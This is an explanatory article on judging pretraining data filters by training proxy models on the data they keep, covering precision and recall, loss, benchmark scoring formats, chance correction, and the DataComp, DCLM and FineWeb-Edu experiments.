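# Judging pretraining data filters by training models on what they keep

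## How training a model can test a data filter

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. It learns to do this mostly in pretraining, the long first phase of training. Developers run the model on an enormous body of text, called the pretraining corpus, and adjust its internal numbers (its parameters) so that it gives higher probabilities to the pieces that actually come next. Much of the corpus usually comes from crawls of the web, and a raw crawl contains spam, menus and duplicate pages alongside encyclopaedia articles, textbooks and, occasionally, material that could help someone build a weapon. Developers therefore use data filters to keep some documents and drop others.

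A quality filter keeps documents that its designers expect to make a model better. A hazard filter removes documents that they expect to teach a dangerous capability. Researchers usually test either kind of filter by training a model, often a small one, on the filtered corpus and comparing its test scores with those of a model trained on other data. A model trained only to judge a dataset in this way is called a proxy model.

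### Classifiers, thresholds and their error rates

Before training, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. Researchers measure corpora in tokens, and large corpora contain trillions of them, far more than any team could read. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) describes data at this scale as "to some degree, unverifiable".

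A document classifier automatically gives each document a score, often a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the document is to belong to a class such as "educational" or "hazardous". One design that needs little compute uses only words and pairs of adjacent words, and learns which of them distinguish a set of approved documents from a random sample of the web. A design that needs more compute starts with a large language model that grades a sample of documents from 0 to 5 against written criteria. A much smaller model then learns to reproduce the grades, because running the large one over the whole corpus would take too much compute.

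The designers also choose a threshold for the score. A quality filter keeps documents that score above it (the top 10%, say), and a hazard filter removes documents that score above it. To test the classifier and threshold together, the designers need documents with known labels. Suppose people label 1,000 documents and find that 100 are hazardous, and a hazard filter flags 120, of which 90 are hazardous. Its precision, the share of flagged documents that are hazardous, is 90/120, or 75%. Its recall, the share of hazardous documents that it flags, is 90/100, or 90%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.82 here. Accuracy is a poor guide when hazardous documents are rare, because a filter that flags nothing would be right about 90% of these documents, compared with 96% for this filter.

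Lowering the threshold flags more documents, which raises recall and usually lowers precision. Precision also depends on how common hazardous documents are. The filter above wrongly flagged 30 of 900 harmless documents. If it ran with the same error rates on a million web pages, of which 100 were hazardous, it would catch 90 of those but also flag about 33,000 harmless pages. Precision would drop from 75% to below 0.3%, and F1 would fall sharply too.

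### Why good labels do not settle the matter

A filter can have an excellent F1, even on a realistic mix of documents, and still make little difference to the trained model. Precision and recall count every document equally, but a model learns more from some documents than from others. If a filter misses one thorough manual and catches fifty news reports that mention the same subject, its recall is 98%, but the manual may matter more than all the reports. The same fact can also appear in many documents. If a thousand pages state a fact and the filter removes 950 of them, document labels can't show whether a model trained on the remaining fifty would still learn it.

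A label records someone's judgement of a page rather than the page's effect on a model. An elegant essay may add little to a corpus that already holds ten thousand like it, while an untidy forum thread with a question and a good answer may add more. The labelled documents may also differ from the real corpus. Designers who lack hazardous documents sometimes ask a language model to write some, and a classifier that recognises those may do worse on old scanned reports or badly formatted web pages. Finally, when a filter removes documents, others take their place in training, so scores can change on subjects the classifier wasn't meant to affect.

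For these reasons, researchers judge a filter by the performance of a model trained on the data it keeps. In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) worked with pairs of images and captions. They call the data that a filter keeps the "induced dataset" and a model trained only on that data the "induced model". They define the filter's performance as the induced model's performance on standard benchmarks, and treat it as separate from the filter's own accuracy at recognising images.

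### The train-and-compare procedure

For language models the procedure runs as follows.

1. Filter. Researchers score every document in a large pool and apply the threshold.

2. Draw equal numbers of tokens. One set comes from the documents that the filter kept. The other comes from a rival filter or, as in *TBDFiltering* (2026), from a uniform random sample of the unfiltered data. A model that sees more text tends to do better whatever the text, so the amounts have to match.

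3. Train with a fixed recipe. Architecture, training code, hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which governs how far each step moves the parameters) and token count stay the same for every dataset.

4. Test. Every model faces the same questions, with the same prompts and the same scoring.

5. Compare. Since only the data differed, researchers can credit the data with the difference in scores, apart from chance.

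Drawing equal numbers is difficult because a filter shrinks the pool. One remedy is to start the filtered side from a larger pool, as Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) did at the AI company Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Another is to repeat documents. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes a one-billion-parameter model trained on each token at most twice, except in Arabic, where the researchers copied the filtered text five times when the filter kept 20% and ten times when it kept 10%. Heavy repetition makes the comparison harder to interpret, since a poor score could come from the filter's choices or from the repetition.

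Researchers used to compare datasets through models that also differed in architecture or training compute, so they could not tell whether the data or one of these other differences had produced the better score. To address this, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, built a public benchmark around a single fixed training recipe.

Proxy models are small to reduce the computation needed for training. By a common estimate, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a model with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the tokens needs a hundredth of the computation. Even so, each threshold needs its own training run, and *MiniCPM4* (2025) calls this method "both expensive and indirect". Two runs on identical data also end with slightly different scores, because the parameters start from random values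 and the documents arrive in random order. A single pair of runs is not enough to measure that variation.

### Loss and perplexity

The most direct test uses held-out text, meaning text that the model never saw in training. At each position the researchers look up the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities:

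loss = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

Here N is the number of tokens and p_i is the probability the model assigns to the i-th token given everything before it. A lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of ln 4, about 1.39, and a perplexity of 4, the same as picking among four equally likely tokens each time.

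For small models, loss has the practical advantage that every token of the held-out text contributes to it, so it can register differences that a set of questions would miss. But a model that has read little medicine will predict a medical article badly partly because it does not know the facts and partly because it does not know how doctors write, and loss does not separate the two. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) warn in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that perplexities from models with different tokenizers are hard to compare, because one tokenizer may cut a document into more and easier tokens than another. A recipe that also uses the same tokenizer for every model avoids this problem.

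### Multiple-choice questions and cloze scoring

Most benchmarks in this field consist of multiple-choice questions and are scored by accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly. There are two ways to ask them. Suppose the question is which planet is nearest the Sun, and the options are Mercury, Venus, Mars and Saturn. In the lettered format, the prompt contains the question and the four options, labelled A to D, and the model's answer is the letter it gives the highest probability. In cloze scoring, the prompt contains only the question. The scoring program appends each planet's name in turn, calculates the probability the model gives it as a continuation, and takes the most probable name as the answer.

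Cloze scoring needs a correction for length because the probability of a phrase is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. A one-token answer with probability 0.05 beats a three-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.3, since 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 is 0.027. Dividing the logarithm of each answer's probability by its number of tokens gives the three-token answer the higher score. Some scorers divide by the number of characters instead. A different correction divides the answer's probability after the question by its probability without the question. This helps unusual phrases, which any model would give a low probability without the question.

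The question format can determine whether a proxy model shows any measurable progress. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tracked a seven-billion-parameter model through its training in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for such tests. On the lettered version of a broad knowledge test, the model scored no better than guessing until it had seen about 400 billion tokens, though cloze scoring had shown improvement much earlier. It had picked up some of the knowledge before it learned to answer with a letter. In strong models, however, cloze scores level off while lettered scores keep rising. Cloze scoring also cannot handle an option such as "none of the above". Gu and colleagues therefore recommend running both formats and keeping the better score, a rule that *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) follows for the OLMo 2 models. When comparing two filters, it is safer to report both formats for both models, because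 the better score may come from a different format for each model, and that difference may account for part of the gap between them.

Both formats usually use few-shot prompting, where the prompt includes a few solved questions, five in a "5-shot" test, before the question being scored. The examples show the model what kind of answer to produce without changing its parameters.

### Correcting for chance

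On four-way questions a model that knows nothing still scores about 25%. Researchers often subtract that share and report what remains as a fraction of some reference:

chance-corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (reference accuracy − chance)

Suppose a model trained on unfiltered data answers 45% of four-option questions correctly and one trained on filtered data answers 35%. Guessing would get 25%, so with the unfiltered model as the reference, the filtered model scores (35 − 25) / (45 − 25) = 0.5. It keeps half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, although its raw accuracy is only ten points lower.

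Studies use different references. Chen and colleagues use the unfiltered model, so a score of 1 means no change. Li and colleagues use perfect accuracy, so a score of 1 means every answer is right. On that scale, the two models above score 0.27 and 0.13.

The formula needs care when the reference model does little better than guessing. Accuracies of 29% and 27% would also give 0.5, although they differ by only two points. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error of a single accuracy in that range is about 1.4 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A score of 0.5 is therefore hard to interpret without the raw accuracies and the number of questions.

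### When a score should fall

A quality filter succeeds when scores rise, but a hazard filter has to lower some scores without changing the rest. Its designers pick a hazard benchmark, which tests knowledge close to a dangerous subject as a proxy for the danger itself, and several retain benchmarks, which test harmless abilities. The hazard benchmark is usually WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions. The designers want the chance-corrected score, relative to the unfiltered model, to be well below 1 on the hazard benchmark and close to 1 on the retain benchmarks. The most informative retain benchmarks cover neighbouring subjects. For example, a filter aimed at biological weapons is likely to weaken the model's knowledge of ordinary biology, which an arithmetic test would not detect.

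A lower score on a hazard benchmark is weaker evidence that a filter works than a higher score on a quality benchmark, because accidents rarely raise scores but can easily lower them. A fault in the training run, a badly built prompt or a format the model has not yet learned would make a quality filter look worse, but could make a hazard filter look successful. Retain benchmarks are included to expose such problems. If a small proxy model would score near chance on the hazard benchmark even without filtering, the filter has almost no room to lower the score, and an unchanged result does not show whether it works.

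### Three inferences from a proxy's score

Nobody trains a proxy model for its own sake, and the step from its scores to a conclusion about the filter takes three inferences.

Using a small model to predict how a filter will affect a large one requires assuming that the results carry over. For a quality filter, it is often enough that the dataset that produces the best model at one billion parameters also does so at seventy billion. Designers of a hazard filter also want to know how much of the hazardous capability the large model will lack. A large model may learn things that a small one could not from a few hazardous documents the filter missed.

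A benchmark score can also mislead about a model's capability. A filter can change the score by changing how much of the corpus shares the test's format, vocabulary or source documents, whether or not that text teaches the ability being tested. A quality filter that favours pages of questions and answers may raise scores on question-answering tests without making the model more useful at anything else. A hazard filter that removes the papers used to write the test questions may lower the hazard score but leave the practical knowledge in the corpus, spread across documents that look nothing like the test. Biderman and colleagues make the general point that researchers now use many benchmarks for purposes they weren't designed for, and that the validity of these uses is unclear.

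The remaining inference is from the model's test score to what it could do later. Someone who has the model's parameters can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller body of text, including the material the filter removed. Someone who can only send it prompts can paste in a document that contains the missing information. Chen and colleagues leave to future work how much of the lost capability either route would recover. A relearning test examines fine-tuning by measuring how much training on the removed subject it takes to restore the score. An open-book test examines prompting by including a passage that contains the answer. This inference matters less for a quality filter, because later training that closes the gap between two models wastes some of the developer's effort but endangers nobody.

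## DataComp and DCLM: one training recipe, many datasets

The fixed-recipe benchmark for text grew out of an earlier one for images. OpenAI's CLIP model has one part that turns a picture into a list of numbers and another that does the same for a caption. Training moves the lists for matching pictures and captions closer together and the lists for mismatched ones further apart. The trained model can then classify a photograph by choosing the category name whose list is closest to the photograph's, even if it wasn't trained on those categories.

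By 2023 several large collections of picture-caption pairs existed, but it was hard to tell from published scores which was best, because the models differed in architecture and training compute. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with accuracies on ImageNet, a standard test of photograph classification. A model trained on OpenAI's private collection of 400 million pairs scored 75.5%. A model with the same architecture and compute trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of 2.3 billion pairs, scored 73.1%. The best model trained on LAION-2B scored 78.5%, but it had a larger architecture and used nine times the compute of OpenAI's model.

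Gadre and colleagues fixed the training recipe so that entrants could change only the data. They supplied a pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Entrants in the filtering track chose a subset of this pool, and entrants in a second track could bring data from elsewhere. The benchmark had four scales, from 4 to 40,000 GPU hours per training run, and used 38 tests to evaluate the trained models.

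Gadre and colleagues fixed the number of examples the model sees in training but let entrants choose the size of the filtered dataset. At the largest scale, keeping 6.4 billion pairs means two passes over them, and keeping 3.2 billion means four. An entry's score therefore reflects how strict its filter is and any harm from repeating the data.

At that scale, training on the unfiltered pool gave 72.3% accuracy on ImageNet. Keeping the 30% of pairs whose picture and caption matched best, according to an existing CLIP model, raised this to 76.4%. The winning filter also required the pictures to resemble ImageNet's training photographs, and it reached 79.2%. It had the best average over all 38 tests too, but on tests of matching captions to pictures it scored 0.608, below the 0.620 for the rule used to build LAION-2B. Some of its ImageNet lead may therefore have come from selecting pictures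 like those in the test. The same concern arises with text filters.

### DCLM's pool, rules and scales

Li and colleagues applied the design to language models in DataComp-LM (DCLM). Their pool holds 240 trillion tokens in 200 billion documents, extracted from Common Crawl pages from 2013 to 2022. They left out later pages to keep text written by language models out of the pool and to give researchers a holdout for future use.

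An entrant picks one of five scales, then one of two tracks. In the filtering track, entrants may use only documents from the pool for that scale. They may use filter models trained on outside data, but they may not add that data to the dataset, for example by having a model "paraphrase" pool documents into text it has memorised. In the mixing track, they may add any freely available source that contains no test data. Entrants may not change the training or evaluation code in either track.

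| Scale | Parameters | Training tokens | H100 hours | Pool (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400M-1x | 412 million | 8.2 billion | 26 | 469 billion |
| 1B-1x | 1.4 billion | 28.8 billion | 240 | 1.64 trillion |
| 3B-1x | 2.8 billion | 55.9 billion | 740 | 3.18 trillion |
| 7B-1x | 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 3,700 | 7.85 trillion |
| 7B-2x | 6.9 billion | 276 billion | 7,300 | 15.7 trillion |

The H100 is a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. "1x" means 20 training tokens per parameter, which earlier research found to be close to the best ratio for a given amount of compute, and "2x" means twice that. Every pool is about 57 times as large as the training run needs, so a filter can discard 98% of the text before the model has to train on any of it twice. Li and colleagues deliberately used smaller pools at the smaller scales. With the largest pool, an entrant at the smallest scale could keep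 less than 0.1% of the text, and a filter that strict could never supply the trillions of tokens that a large model needs.

Li and colleagues evaluate each finished model on 53 tests and average 22 of them into a score called CORE. They chose those 22 because they give a fairly steady signal even for small models. Some are science questions or quiz-show clues, and others involve supplying the last word of a story or closing a sequence of brackets. CORE is scaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100. They report separately on MMLU, a set of four-option questions in 57 subjects. At the 1B-1x scale, nearly all the models they trained scored between 24% and 26% on the lettered version of MMLU, which is about what guessing would give, so comparisons at that scale depend on CORE.

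### Eight ways to choose the same number of tokens

Li and colleagues ran 416 experiments as baselines for future entrants. To compare filters, they started from a reproduction of RefinedWeb, an earlier dataset whose makers had used fixed rules to remove spam and duplicates without judging quality. They applied seven selection methods to it and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter proxy model on each result.

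| Selection method | What it keeps | CORE at 1B-1x |
|---|---|---|
| PageRank | Pages from the most linked-to websites | 26.1 |
| SemDedup | One page from each group with similar content | 27.1 |
| Classifier on BGE features | Pages whose numerical summary resembles that of approved text | 27.2 |
| None (RefinedWeb reproduction) | Everything that passed the fixed rules | 27.5 |
| AskLLM | Pages that a language model calls suitable for training | 28.6 |
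| Perplexity | Pages that a small model finds easy to predict | 29.0 |
| Top-k average logits | Pages whose words are often among a small model's likeliest guesses | 29.2 |
| fastText | Pages whose words resemble those of approved text | 30.2 |

FastText, one of the simplest methods, won. It is a lightweight classifier that uses only words and pairs of adjacent words, and Li and colleagues trained it on 200,000 approved documents and 200,000 random web documents. AskLLM requires running a full language model on each page to get a yes or no, and their best version used a model with seven billion parameters. Running it over a web-scale corpus would have taken far more compute, and the proxy trained on the pages it selected did worse.

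It is unclear how much of this ranking would hold in a second set of runs. Li and colleagues admit that they "could not sufficiently explore run-to-run variation". Their paper reports scores of 30.2, 31.1 and 31.7 for the winning dataset in different comparisons at this scale. Some of the spread may come from differences in how they removed duplicates, but it is wider than the one-point gap between fastText and the runner-up. FastText's 2.7-point lead over no filter is more convincing, particularly because a similar gain appeared with larger models.

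### The choice of examples

Someone has to choose the examples of good text used to train a classifier. Earlier developers had often used Wikipedia, books or pages that Reddit users had linked to. Li and colleagues instead took half their examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and responses, and half from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They used the question and its highest-voted answer from each ELI5 thread.

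They tested this choice with 6.9-billion-parameter models at 7B-1x, keeping the top 10% of documents each time. Using OpenHermes plus ELI5 as the examples gave a CORE score of 41.0. Wikipedia gave 35.7, the Reddit-linked pages 34.7, and a mixture of both with books 37.5. A model trained with the same settings on text that hadn't been filtered by the classifier scored 38.3. Filtering with any of the three conventional sets of examples was therefore apparently worse than not using the classifier, and a developer who had tried only those sets might have concluded that classifiers don't help.

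The share of documents kept mattered less than the examples used to train the classifier. Keeping the top 15% instead of the top 10% lowered the CORE score from 41.0 to 39.8, and keeping 20% lowered it to 38.7, about the same as using no classifier. Li and colleagues chose 10% and called the resulting 3.8 trillion tokens DCLM-Baseline. After this filter and the earlier cleaning, less than 2% of the original pool remained.

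With a filter this good, adding reputable sources no longer helped. Replacing a third of the training text with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and code raised CORE by 2.2 points for C4, an older web dataset, but lowered it by 1.2 for DCLM-Baseline. Filtering the added sources with the fastText classifier did not reverse the loss. These runs were at the 1B-1x scale, though, where a difference of about a point is weak evidence.

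### Human judgements of usefulness

Li and colleagues also checked whether people could have picked the better data by reading it. They asked 16 English-speaking graduate students and professors in AI to judge whether each of 499 random pages would be useful for training a language model. Three people read each page, and the instructions encouraged them to look at the list of tests. One example of a bad document was a page of dial-in details for a telephone prayer group, and one example of a good document was a recipe for noodles with mushrooms.

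The readers agreed with one another 71% of the time on average. Li and colleagues took the majority vote on each page and measured how well the filters' scores reproduced it. Their measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a filter scores a randomly chosen approved page above a randomly chosen rejected one, so a filter that guesses gets 50%. AskLLM matched the readers' votes best, at about 82%, but its proxy scored only about 28.5 on CORE. The best and worst fastText filters both matched the votes about 73% of the time, although the proxies for several fastText filters scored above 31.

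The pattern was no clearer on individual tests. Filters that agreed more with the readers did somewhat better on one question-answering test and somewhat worse on another, and in both cases agreement accounted for less than 30% of the variation in scores. Li and colleagues suspect that people choose documents that are too alike, but did not test this.

ROC-AUC could understate the value of the readers' judgements. It measures how well a filter orders pages across the whole scale, but these filters kept only about the top 15%, which is about 75 pages in a sample of 499. The result is still evidence against validating a filter by labels alone, because AI researchers who had seen the list of tests couldn't reliably identify which filter would produce the better model.

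### Whether the winner depends on the recipe or the scale

A fixed recipe makes the comparison fair, but a dataset could still rank first only under that recipe. To test this, Li and colleagues trained models on three datasets with five combinations of learning rate and weight decay (which keeps parameters from growing too large). DCLM-Baseline came first and C4 last with every combination. Scores from DCLM's transformer also correlated strongly with those from two other architectures, including Mamba, which works quite differently.

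The size of the gain is less stable. At 7B-1x with a low learning rate, the fastText filter raised MMLU from 25.4% to 29.2%. With a higher learning rate, it raised MMLU from 25.5% to 38.3%. Li and colleagues describe the benefits of better data and better settings as independent and additive, which is roughly right for CORE but doesn't fit these MMLU figures. The better settings barely changed the score of the model trained on unfiltered data but added nine points to that of the model trained on filtered data, probably because only the filtered model had begun to score above chance. This matters most for hazard filters, because the size of the drop measured with a proxy may change with the training recipe.

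To test whether small training runs predict the results of larger ones, Li and colleagues compared results for ten datasets at 7B-1x with results for the same datasets at three smaller scales. The correlations were 0.838 for 400M-1x, 0.956 for 1B-1x and 0.982 for 3B-1x. They present this as evidence that datasets rank consistently across scales, but the figures are Pearson's r, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line. A few very good or very bad datasets can produce a high r even when those in the middle change places. The correlations are also uncertain because they rest on only ten datasets. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.44 to 0.96 for the correlation of 0.838.

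The top of the ranking was different at the smallest scale. FineWeb-Edu, a dataset filtered with a language model's grades, scored 18.3 there and DCLM-Baseline 18.0. DCLM-Baseline led by 30.2 to 26.6 at 1B-1x and by 44.8 to 38.7 at 7B-1x. DataComp had a larger reversal. The filter that won at its largest scale averaged only 0.144 at the smallest, where the caption-matching filter it later beat averaged 0.173. Gadre and colleagues computed rank correlations between pairs of scales, which ranged from 0.71 to 0.90. On these figures alone, a 26-hour run can rule out a bad dataset but can't reliably choose between two good ones.

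### Copied questions and familiar formats

The fastText filter keeps pages that resemble instructions with responses or questions with answers. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the examples the filter approves as dominated by such text rather than encyclopaedic or book-style prose. MMLU and much of CORE also consist of questions and answers. The filter may therefore have raised scores partly by selecting text that resembles the benchmarks, and the low score for Wikipedia may mean only that encyclopaedia articles don't resemble benchmark questions.

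Li and colleagues addressed the most damaging version of this objection, that the filter had let in the test questions themselves. They searched DCLM-Baseline for pages containing both an MMLU question and at least one of its answer options, and deleted the matching text. For long questions they searched only for the last sentence, to miss fewer copies. The search flagged 0.007% of the samples, compared with 0.009% in FineWeb-Edu. They then trained a new 7B-2x model on the remaining text. It scored 52.7% on MMLU, compared with 51.8% for the model trained on the original data. With the same procedure for HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 78.4%.

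Deleting the copied questions did not lower the scores, which is good evidence that copying did not cause the gains. The evidence against paraphrase is weaker, because the search looked for matching strings and would miss a reworded question. The deletion also doesn't test whether the gains came from practice with the question-and-answer format. A page of chemistry revision questions, none of them from MMLU, would stay in the data, and a model trained on thousands of such pages would get a lot of practice at following a question with an answer.

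In the same paper, Li and colleagues show that the measured gap between two datasets can depend heavily on the scoring format. They tested models trained on DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu at the 7B-2x scale. The DCLM-Baseline model led by close to ten points on MMLU in the lettered format, but the two models did about equally well with cloze scoring. There are two possible explanations, which could both be true. The DCLM-Baseline model may have mainly learned to handle lettered questions, or cloze scoring may no longer separate strong models. The paper has evidence for the second explanation, since three well-known models scored between 43% and 44% with cloze scoring but between 56% and 62% in the lettered format.

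Later work on how such classifiers choose makes the objection less simple. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, point out that an ideal classifier trained on approved text and web text gives document x the score

s(x) = p_approved(x) / (p_approved(x) + p_web(x))

where each p is the probability of finding such a document in that set. The order of the scores depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. Suppose tutorials make up 2% of the approved set and 1% of the web, while worked exam answers make up 0.5% of the approved set and 0.01% of the web. The ratio is 2 for tutorials and 50 for exam answers, so the classifier ranks exam answers far higher, although tutorials are four times as common in the approved set. What it selects is text unlike the ordinary web, in whatever direction the approved set points.

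Nait Saada and colleagues then trained 350-million-parameter models on data filtered with various approved sets, including OpenHermes plus ELI5. As filtering became stricter, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally improved, but the models' loss on the approved text fell and then rose again, so the filter was not simply reproducing its examples. For another approved set, they found that the documents with the highest classifier scores were also nearest to ARC-Easy in a numerical map of content. They conclude that the quality such a filter captures is "closely related to stylistic or domain similarity". Stricter filtering may therefore improve accuracy because the text it keeps resembles the tests.

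Classifiers can respond to form. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, a language model reworded 100,000 web pages in Wikipedia's style, under instructions to preserve the information, and three quality classifiers gave the new versions higher scores on average. DCLM's classifier was not among the three, and the experiment did not include training a model on the reworded pages. A decisive test would need to train one proxy model on facts written as prose and another on the same facts written as questions and answers, then compare the models' scores.

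The benchmark's choice of tests also shaped its winner in a more obvious way. Li and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on DCLM-Baseline do less well at code and mathematics, and attribute this to their own focus on language understanding. Their largest model, trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, most of them from DCLM-Baseline, solved only 2.1% of a set of school arithmetic problems. Fine-tuning on instructions raised that to 52.5% but slightly lowered CORE and MMLU, the scores they had used to choose the filter.

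### Use and challenges since 2024

Researchers still use both benchmarks, but DataComp's pool is shrinking because it distributes web addresses and captions rather than the images themselves, and many of the addresses no longer work. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that its researchers could download only 99.6 million of the original 128 million pairs at DataComp's second-smallest scale. They had to rerun every other filter on those pairs because the old scores came from a different pool. DCLM avoids this problem by hosting the text itself.

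Because the smallest scale requires little compute, researchers have also used AI agents to design filters for it. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes a filter for DataComp, submits the resulting subset, checks the score and revises the filter. Each cycle takes about four hours on one H100. An agent that keeps revising against the same 38 tests could overfit the filter to them. To guard against overfitting by people, Gadre and colleagues kept three more test sets secret, but they planned to release them after a year.

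DCLM-Baseline has become the standard comparison for new filters. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses DCLM's cleaned pool and its fastText filter as the baseline, and *MiniCPM4* uses OpenHermes and ELI5 among the approved examples for a new classifier. *FLUX* (2026) criticises DCLM's pipeline for accepting or rejecting whole documents, which loses good passages on messy pages. It reports keeping 9.7% more tokens than DCLM and getting a higher average score. That comparison used models of 530 million parameters, close to the scale at which DCLM's own ranking was least reliable.

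In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) raise a more basic challenge by asking which dataset gives the best model when compute is unlimited. They drew about 670 million tokens at random from DCLM's pool and made five filtered versions with DCLM's code. They trained models of up to a billion parameters on each dataset, repeating the data as often as it helped, and measured loss on three other collections of text. With little compute, the unfiltered data was the worst choice, but for models of 330 million parameters or more it eventually overtook all five filtered versions, including DCLM-Baseline.

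Part of the reason is that the full DCLM filter kept only 2.1% of the sample, or about 14 million tokens, which a model soon exhausts. DCLM's own scales supply 57 times as much text as the model will read, so a strict filter still leaves enough. But Mohri and colleagues also found that larger models could learn from text that looks worthless. Adding pages with the words in random order usually lowered the final loss of a 330-million-parameter model, given enough training. The same may hold for garbled or fragmentary pages that a hazard filter misses.

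Mohri and colleagues extrapolate from larger samples to estimate that training on the whole 240-trillion-token pool could become better than training on its RefinedWeb-filtered version at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. DCLM's largest scale uses about 10²² operations, so its filter rankings apply to budgets far below that point.

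## FineWeb-Edu: language-model grades tested by training runs

DCLM fixed the training recipe so that outsiders could compete on data, while a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, used a fixed recipe to make its own design decisions. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team turned 96 snapshots of Common Crawl into FineWeb, a public dataset of 15 trillion tokens. They trained small models on the output of each candidate processing step and kept the steps that raised the scores. They then used a large language model's grades to select FineWeb-Edu, a 1.3-trillion-token subset of educational text.

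### Choosing tests that a small model can register

The proxy models had 1.71 billion parameters. Most runs for comparing filters used about 28 billion tokens, and runs to confirm the cumulative gains used 350 billion. For each version of the data, Penedo and colleagues trained two models on different random samples, with different starting parameters, and averaged the scores. Averaging somewhat reduces the effect of run-to-run variation, which Li and colleagues left largely unexplored in DCLM. Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 models in total, using about 80,000 H100 hours.

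The researchers wanted benchmarks that give an early signal, and applied three criteria. Scores had to vary little between models trained on different samples of the same dataset, because otherwise a difference between two datasets might be luck. They had to rise steadily or almost steadily during training, or the ranking of datasets would depend on when training stopped. They also had to be above chance for models of this size, because a test can't separate good data from bad if every model scores at chance.

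The FineWeb team chose eight multiple-choice benchmarks. One is MMLU, two (ARC and OpenBookQA) test science knowledge, and the other five, including HellaSwag and PIQA, mostly test common sense about everyday situations.

These criteria exclude any ability that appears only in larger models or after longer training, so a dataset gets no credit for preparing a model for advanced mathematics or for writing long answers. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that academic benchmarks, given to models without instruction tuning, may not reflect how people use language models. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a longer web report on the same work, says that human ratings of the models' outputs would arguably be the most reliable comparison, but that they are expensive and slow.

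The requirement that small models beat chance may rule out a test of specialist weapons knowledge, because they know so little about the subject. Yet the designers of a hazard filter may need that test most.

### Duplicates, and what a small sample misses

Penedo and colleagues expected that removing duplicate pages across all 96 snapshots would help, but it reduced the data to 4 trillion tokens and barely improved the proxy's scores. To find out why, they trained one model on the 10% of a 2013 snapshot that had survived and another on the text they had removed from it. The removed text produced the better model. When they looked at the surviving pages, they found more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted text than in the removed text. They switched to removing duplicates within each snapshot, which left 20 trillion tokens and gave better scores.

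Small samples hide duplicates, however. Penedo and colleagues simulated a 20-trillion-token corpus in which every document appears 100 times. In a random sample of one billion tokens, almost every document appeared only once, so the repetition would not affect a proxy model trained on that sample, but a full-sized model would train on many repeated documents.

Rare documents raise a similar problem for hazard filters. Suppose a filter misses fifty dangerous manuals in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. A model trained on the whole corpus would be trained on all fifty, but the proxy is trained on a random sample of 28 billion tokens, which contains about one document in 536. That sample has roughly a 9% chance of including any of the manuals.

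Small differences between filters are also hard to interpret. Penedo and colleagues tested 16 hand-made rules, such as dropping pages where few lines end in punctuation, and the average scores all fell between 42.0% and 42.9%. When results are this close, a rule will sometimes score best by chance. But the three rules they chose raised the average by about one point when combined, and longer runs also showed a gain.

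### From grades to a classifier

For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Meta's language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct grade 460,000 random pages from a 2024 snapshot. Their prompt awards points cumulatively. A page earns the first point if it contains some basic information relevant to education, even among advertisements. It earns a third if it is coherent and introduces concepts from school curricula, a fourth if it resembles a textbook chapter or tutorial, perhaps with exercises and solutions, and a fifth if it is outstanding teaching material. The team focused the prompt on primary and grade-school teaching to keep the model from favouring highly technical pages such as research abstracts.

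To score all of FineWeb, the team trained a much smaller classifier to predict the grades. It uses an existing embedding model to turn a page into a list of numbers, and a linear regression to turn those numbers into a grade. The team trained only the regression, on 410,000 of the graded pages. Scoring the dataset then took 6,000 H100 hours. The embedding model has a context window of 512 tokens, as *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* notes, so the classifier grades a long document only on its opening. A hazard filter built this way would miss a dangerous passage halfway through a long manual.

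Penedo and colleagues report an F1 of 82% for separating pages graded 3 or higher from the rest. The page for Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier* gives the results for 46,867 held-out pages in enough detail to check this:

| Llama's grade | Classifier keeps | Classifier drops |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or higher | 2,679 | 1,660 |
| 2 or lower | 834 | 41,694 |

Precision on the educational pages is therefore 76% and recall is 62%, which gives an F1 of 68%. The F1 for the pages to be dropped is 97%. The average of the two is 83%, so the published figure is probably this kind of average. Averaging makes the filter look better at finding educational pages than it is, because 91% of the pages belong in the easier class.

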